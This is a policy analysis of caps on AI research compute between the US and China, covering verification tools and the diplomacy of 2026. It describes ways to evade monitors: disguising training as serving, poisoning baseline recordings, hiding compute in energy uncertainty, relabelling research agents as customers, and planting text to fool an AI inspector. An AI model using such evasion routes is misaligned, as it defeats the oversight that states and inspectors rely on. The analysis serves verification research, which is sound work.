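C is research compute, and quadrupling it only doubles the speed. P is how productive the current AI makes research. P rises tenfold between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If total compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to research, the equation gives 18 months to get from the first AI to the second. The other rows below apply the same equation to a company that starts with 100,000 chips.

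| Rule | Research chips | Time between the two milestones |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50,000, doubling every six months | 18 months |
| 20% of all chips | 20,000, doubling every six months | 23.5 months |
| Fixed number of chips | 20,000 throughout | 50 months |
| Cap lowered to keep progress at its starting speed | 20,000, falling to 200 | 128 months |

The percentage cap gains less than six months. The last rule gains more than nine years, but it requires a hundredfold cut in research compute to cancel a tenfold increase in productivity, because speed depends on the square root of compute. The 18-month figure and the square-root relationship are both assumptions, so the exact times matter less than the differences between the rules.

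### Who would measure efficiency

States could index a cap to efficiency by dividing the original number of chips by the efficiency gain since the agreement began, but nobody knows that gain precisely. The Institute for Progress thinks the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year, which would reduce a cap of 20,000 chips to 2,000 or fewer after one year. Ho's 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold would put the new cap between 400 and 10,000. The efficiency of running agents might also improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training.

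Evaluators could measure the gain more directly by giving old and new agents the same research tasks and comparing the chip-hours they need. The company would want its new agent to look inefficient, because a smaller measured gain would let it keep more chips. AI Futures Project would use a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, include private tests that are harder to manipulate, and let third parties test internal models. Governments could then revise the cap on a schedule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already allows this kind of revision to its limits on training runs after it takes effect.

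Two states would also have to decide whether to share an index. If each state had its own, a company that discovered a better method would lose chips, which would give it a good reason to hide the discovery. With a common index, the state whose software improved more slowly would lose chips because of its rival's progress.

AI Futures Project also suggests a rule that would not require measuring efficiency. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Inspectors would need to know which model was running and when it finished training, but the rule alone would not limit how many copies a company could run.

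### Telling training from serving with power meters

Inspectors can count chips on a visit, but they also need to know what the chips do afterwards. Power readings can help distinguish training a model from running it for users. A chip's power use dips briefly each time training updates the model's internal settings, but not when the model is answering users' requests.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, serving and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training as serving, testing the software on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the four at least 99%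 of the time. The fourth, which mixes small updates into a lot of ordinary serving, escaped detection in 12–52% of recordings until they added a rule that looks for a dip in the current, which raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which would reduce the gain from cheating.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one chip and flagged anything that looked different. In a day-long test, this caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. But an operator could corrupt the method by secretly training while inspectors made the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one hidden run completely, without causing any alarms on permitted work.

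False alarms are another difficulty. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips, each with its own probe, would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a much lower rate or would have to monitor only a sample of the chips.

A single power meter for a whole building would be cheaper. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that software tracking this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulated data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise required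 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. However, the simulation treated small training runs as normal background, and enforcing a cap on research experiments would require counting those runs.

Power meters are relatively acceptable to companies because their readings don't directly show a model or its data. The readings still carry some risk, since researchers have used similar physical signals to recover parts of a model's design and even its weights. A company might therefore insist that the meter report only whether it has detected undeclared work.

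### How much work a power meter could miss

A cap limits how much computing an operator does, and electricity use is a poor measure of that. The energy needed for one calculation depends on settings the operator controls, such as how precisely the chip stores numbers and how fast it runs. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the rest for hidden work, and the meter will still show the expected total.

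Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive how much work this could hide. If the chips have enough spare time and the energy used by cooling and other equipment is known, the limit is

hidden work = declared work × (uncertainty in energy per declared calculation) / (energy per hidden calculation)

Suppose declared work takes up 60% of a site's capacity, and each declared calculation could plausibly use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3 units of energy. If a hidden calculation uses 0.6 units, the operator could hide work equal to 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 30% of the site's capacity.

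In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, an operator trying to fool the meter could hide at least 41% of capacity. The most an operator could hide fell to 5.9% if verifiers could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions. At a site of 100,000 chips, that would be at least 41,000 hidden chips in the first case and up to 5,900 in the second. Even 5,900 exceeds the indexed cap of 5,000 in the earlier example, so an operator could more than double its permitted research without the meter detecting it.

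### Network taps

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that computes a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving. The company keeps the data, and inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and ask the company to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters let the company see everything the device sends to inspectors and confirm that no secrets leave with the fingerprints.

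The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop a company from taking the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the work itself. This is a serious limitation for automated research, because an agent can run an experiment and use the result inside the data centre.

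A simpler approach would physically limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the data that chips must exchange during a large training run. However, research agents could still send text to one another over the slow connections and run small experiments within a single group.

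### Attestations from the chips

Nvidia chips already report their temperature, power, memory use and other quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to recognise training with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of chip. Accuracy fell to 43–87% against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the detector. The method reveals nothing about a model's weights or training data, but the operator's own software passes on the readings, so a cheating operator could fake them.

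To prevent this, a chip could use a secret key stored inside it to sign its readings and a statement of the code it is running. Some chips already do a limited version of this. However, anyone who extracted the key could forge the signature, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It describes a stronger version in which a separate secure processor monitors each chip inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers might be able to develop and test one design in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Officials in China and the United States might still distrust a security processor made in the other country.

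### Re-running samples of work

Inspectors can check a company's records by repeating a small sample of the computing, much as tax authorities audit some returns to deter false claims on the rest. Running a recorded request through the same model again should produce the recorded answer. But chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, for most common ways of running models on Nvidia chips, verifiers can reproduce answers exactly if the company records a few details, such as how many requests the chip handled together. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check a sample, however large the company.

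*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends the idea to training by splitting a run into blocks that verifiers can repeat separately, allowing for small rounding differences. They would repeat the blocks in a sealed part of a processor that keeps the model hidden.

Re-running can show that declared work happened, which makes the lower figure of 5.9% possible for power meters. Re-running alone would not reveal work that the company left out of its records. Two rival states would also need a data centre that both trusted with their companies' models, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

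### Trusted AI inspectors

An AI inspector, like the one Scher suggested for policing a research ban, would read confidential records, report only a verdict, and then have its memory wiped. It could in principle judge the purpose of a piece of work, which none of the other tools can do directly. The Institute for Progress gives no test results for the idea and warns that a company might plant text to trick the inspector into approving forbidden work. It expects inspectors and cheats to compete constantly, and recommends requiring several kinds of evidence to agree. Both states would also have to trust the inspector, and trust that neither had trained it to overlook certain things.

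### Telling research agents from customers' agents

When enforcing a cap, training is easier to recognise than research done with a finished model. A research agent that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments uses a finished model, just as a customer's agent does. Both may run the same model on the same chips and produce the same kind of power readings. Only experiments that involve training would look different, and a company could run those as part of a final training run that the cap did not cover.

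The remaining clues are who sent the request, what it contained and where the answer went, but none is conclusive. Some of a company's customers do AI research themselves, and one might be a front for the company. A request to fix a slow piece of training code could come from a university student or from the team building the next model. Companies could screen requests for AI research, but they would still have to prove to outsiders that the screening covered everything.

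| Tool | Training or serving? | Research agent or customer's agent? | What the other state would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Usually | No | Power readings, or just an alarm |
| Network taps | Partly, from where data goes and how much there is | Perhaps, if the company opens the traffic to automated checks | Fingerprints of the traffic |
| Chip attestations | Yes, if nobody can forge them | Only if the two kinds of agent run different software | Signed statements about the code |
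| Re-running samples | Yes, for declared work | No, but it can confirm the records that an inspector reads | Whether the records match |
| AI inspectors | Yes | Possibly | A verdict |

Mistaking research for customer work would be serious because far more of the site's chips serve customers than do research. In the 100,000-chip example, 80,000 chips serve customers. If the company passed off research as customer requests on a tenth of them, it would gain 8,000 research chips, putting it 40% over the cap. Once indexing had cut the cap to 5,000, relabelling about a twentieth of the serving work would double the company's research compute.

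Governments could make it easier to tell research from customer use by requiring companies to keep research chips in separate buildings. Inspectors could count those chips directly and use network taps to check that the other buildings sent answers only to outside customers. A company could still run research in those other buildings by opening a customer account under another name. It might also pay another provider to run the research, so a cap would have to apply to all the computing power a company used rather than to each site separately.

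The Institute for Progress suggests several mock agreements that engineers could practise on. One allows serving AI models but no early-stage training. A much harder one allows a certain kind of training only if it is meant to make AI systems safer, which the institute says may be impossible to verify even in principle. A cap on research agents has a similar problem because it also depends on what the computing power is used for.

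### How close the tools are to use

The Institute for Progress considers none of these tools mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used. Equipment is a major obstacle, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. Published tests show that some of the methods work on single chips or in simulations, but are far from showing that they work in a data centre whose owner is trying to defeat them.

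The institute wants a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to provide shared test equipment and build a pilot data centre in which inspectors could verify all the work. It also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for catching the others. That would be a better test than asking inventors to attack their own designs, although even the best team would probably be a weaker adversary than a national intelligence agency.

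The institute thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would have to use cruder methods, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips. That could work sooner than an approach that depends on better devices, but companies would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings where they keep their most valuable secrets.

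### Undeclared chips

These tools apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Small hidden clusters are the hardest to find, and they matter more under a strict cap. A secret cluster of 5,000 chips would add a quarter to a research programme capped at 20,000 but double one capped at 5,000. Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, but the ban would depend on tracking almost every AI chip from the factory onwards.

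### How quickly a state could drop the cap

A company could probably abandon a cap within days by moving chips that serve customers to research. How much warning a rival had would then depend on how quickly the extra research produced a dangerous capability gap.

Suppose both states improve threefold a year under the cap, and one moves all 100,000 of its chips to research despite a cap of 20,000, giving it five times the research compute. If speed again depends on the square root of compute, its research goes 2.2 times as fast, which raises its improvement to almost twelvefold a year. After about ten months, it would lead by a factor of 3.2, the gap that the slower state could tolerate in an earlier example.

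If indexing had already cut the cap to 5,000 chips, the same decision would increase research compute twentyfold and make research 4.5 times as fast, so the gap would open in less than four months. A rival that needed three months to respond would have to discover the change within about three weeks. A stricter cap therefore slows research more while it lasts but leaves less warning if it fails. The warning would be even shorter if better agents sped up research further, but the rival could gain time by dropping its own cap.

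A withdrawal would be obvious if the state expelled inspectors or disconnected their equipment. A state that wanted a head start would be more likely to leave the equipment running and relabel research agents as customers, because the tools are worst at detecting that kind of evasion. Slow connections between groups of chips would give some extra warning of a large training run, since a company would have to rewire the building first. They would not delay research agents, which could start work on the customers' chips immediately.

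## What the United States and China have said and agreed

Any limit that reassured both the United States and China would need an agreement between them. So far they have agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither step limits the speed of AI research or commits either side to disclose how fast its research is moving.

### The September agreement

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments then published lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes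 the fact sheet's passage on AI alongside the version from China's State Council, which matches the ministry's.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

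"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, still uses "AI". "Super intelligence" had no legal definition at the time. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump gave regulators 60 days to write one. If the definition covered only the most advanced systems, the two governments would have promised to discuss different incidents.

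Neither passage mentions automated research, internal deployment or research compute, and neither does the rest of the Chinese list. The governments also left "incident" undefined. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing was changing its position on AI. The journalist said that China had favoured broad international rules, but that the new arrangement looked more like the narrow American approach of safety talks and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, avoided the question. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), from China's state news agency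 Xinhua, adds that he linked such talks to "strategic stability" between the two countries. In arms control that phrase usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, but here the governments use it for their whole relationship.

### The Shenzhen meeting

The two leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

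The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise could reduce the danger of a machine starting a war, but a state could keep it and still make a sudden jump in capability. Bessent also said in the interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

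It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) expected it to be held in Shenzhen, so the leaders' conversation about AI may have replaced it. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried after the leaders' meeting mentions no separate round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

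### A warning in the Party's journal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came much closer to discussing runaway research than either government had. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the journal's term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which might describe only rapid progress.

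Readers also disagree about how much authority the article has. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, says it contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The article doesn't call for slowing down.

An essay on *Qiushi*'s website in June is a reason for caution. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) describes AI as a tool with no will of its own and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. The essay came from a different journal, *Hongqi Wengao*, so its contrast with the November article may reflect a change of mind over five months or just different authors. The November article is good evidence that the Party's editors now accept an intelligence explosion as a serious topic, but weak evidence that Beijing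 would negotiate a limit on one. Still, an American official who wanted to raise the subject could now quote the Party's own journal.

China's security officials have worried more about what people might do with AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September that puts social stability first and doesn't mention human extinction. But Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His concern is close to the fear of a capability jump because it is about what a rival can suddenly do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote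 that China was still sharpening its swords when the other side "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

### What Chinese developers say about self-improvement

Some leading Chinese companies openly want AI that improves itself. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Chinese companies seem to him to have started taking human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. If so, they may see self-improvement as ordinary engineering and find it odd that anyone would want a treaty about it.

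Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on a chip. In a September post on his personal blog, he predicted that AI would probably match him within six months to a year (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Better kernels get more out of the chips a company already has, which is particularly valuable in a country short of chips. Liu said that he carried on because other companies would develop their models anyway, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply and openly. He is only one employee, but his reasoning is what one would expect from someone in a race that nobody can leave unilaterally.

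Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), which would not reassure an American official.

### Why American officials doubt China

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier through talent, distillation and loopholes in export controls.

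An American official who believes these accusations would expect any Chinese declaration of domestic data centres to be incomplete, because it would leave out both rented chips and copied abilities. The official would also have little past disclosure to compare it with. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in this argument.

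### Why Chinese observers doubt the United States

When news of the planned talks broke in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. They expected the United States to tighten its controls regardless, and to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency by doing so. Yang made the same argument in a June essay, describing an "external blockade" that could force China to find methods that need less computing power. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

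China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) is a friendlier commentary on the September agreement. It welcomes the dialogue as a way to reduce misjudgement, but says that technology and trade barriers raise costs and leave less room for cooperation. Washington has kept the most important of those barriers, export controls on chips, out of the talks. Wang reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the controls were not on the agenda, and describes the arrangement as a hotline for crashes that has nothing to do with the race. Leaving chips out made an agreement easier, but it also removed the subject on which China most wants concessions in return.

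Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, Thorbecke writes. A Chinese official could find support for that view in Anthropic's publications. In May the company argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. In July it endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's development that month.

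Anthropic argues for a lead on the grounds that companies and governments in a close race will cut corners on safety. That may well be true, but a longer American lead would also increase the shift in power that China has reason to fear, and China would have to take American restraint on trust. The Chinese suspicion makes much more sense when applied to a joint limit, which could freeze the present order, than to an American company that slows down alone and so gives its Chinese competitors time to catch up.

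The two sides disagree on how large the American lead is. Wang cites a Stanford comparison in which the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55% of direct contests, and concludes that the gap has almost closed. Anthropic estimates the lead at several months at least. Both estimates are based on released models, so neither covers what companies have not released.

### What the incident channel could carry

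Wang connects the channel with a near miss. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. CNN revealed this on 18 September, citing four sources. Two days later, Chinese and American officials met in New York for the eight hours of talks that led to the channel. Wang infers the connection from the dates, and neither government has said that there is one.

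A channel suits that kind of emergency, in which one side needs to ask a question or correct a mistake within hours, but four events from 2026 suggest that it is much less suited to a capability jump.

| Event | Would it count as an incident? | What a message could have done |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrongly reports nuclear components on a Chinese ship | Probably | Let the United States check before boarding |
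| OpenAI's models break into another company's systems | Probably, if the victim were Chinese | Explain that no government had ordered the attack |
| Anthropic finds that a new model is far better at hacking | Perhaps not, since nothing has gone wrong | Give the other side time to strengthen its defences |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss starts to fall seven times as fast | Almost certainly not | Reveal the change months before OpenAI published it |

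The last event is the most relevant to a rival worried about speed, but it is the least likely to be reported through the channel, because research that goes unusually well is not an accident. OpenAI would also have had to tell the US government before the government could tell China, and current American law would not have required OpenAI to do so.

Either government could use the channel to say that it has had no jump, but the message would not be evidence, because a state that was secretly accelerating would send the same one. How much a government can infer from silence depends on how reliably the other side would report a jump. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has had one. If the rival would report nine jumps out of ten, silence lowers that chance to about 2%. If the rival would report only one in ten, silence lowers it to about 18%. The current situation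 is closer to the second case, since neither government has promised to report jumps at all.

The basic arrangements for the channel were unsettled when the agreement came out, and Wang describes it as still a concept. He says China had not made clear who would run its end, and the two sides had not settled who decides when something seriously threatens national security. China wanted equal terms, so that Washington could not set the threshold alone. China's military also refused to answer an American hotline call after the 2023 balloon incident. In their September talks, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might help prevent another unanswered call, although China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not connect it with AI.

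The channel would be most useful after a jump became visible. If an American model suddenly began finding flaws in Chinese software, Washington could explain what had happened, say which company was responsible and offer help with repairs. That might keep Beijing from reacting to the event out of fear, though Beijing would not learn what the next model could do.

### Using the dialogue to prepare

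Regular talks are a better place than an emergency channel to discuss the speed of research. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability growth, and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on both tasks. The Institute for Progress says this would keep cooperation possible.

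Guidelines could begin by listing the changes that each government would report, such as a sharp rise in the pace of internal models. The list could include early-warning indicators, which Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest reporting. The two sides would also have to exchange figures every few months, because with yearly talks they could learn of an acceleration too late, as in the earlier chip example.

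Trump said in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that aggressive joint action is very hard because both countries value AI in their competition with each other. Other analysts expected only modest steps. Fudan University's AI governance centre, writing about the May summit in Beijing, finds the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University, 2026). China Economic Net's proposed topics for the dialogue include joint risk assessment and the handling of sudden dangers, but not the pace of research.

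Preparing to verify an agreement is probably the easiest of these steps, because neither country would have to give up any capability or admit that it was ahead. American and Chinese engineers could try out their instruments together, as American and Soviet scientists did at nuclear test sites in 1988. For instance, they could test power meters or network taps on a small cluster that contained no company's secrets. They would learn which methods work, and each government would have some evidence of its own if it later wanted a limit.
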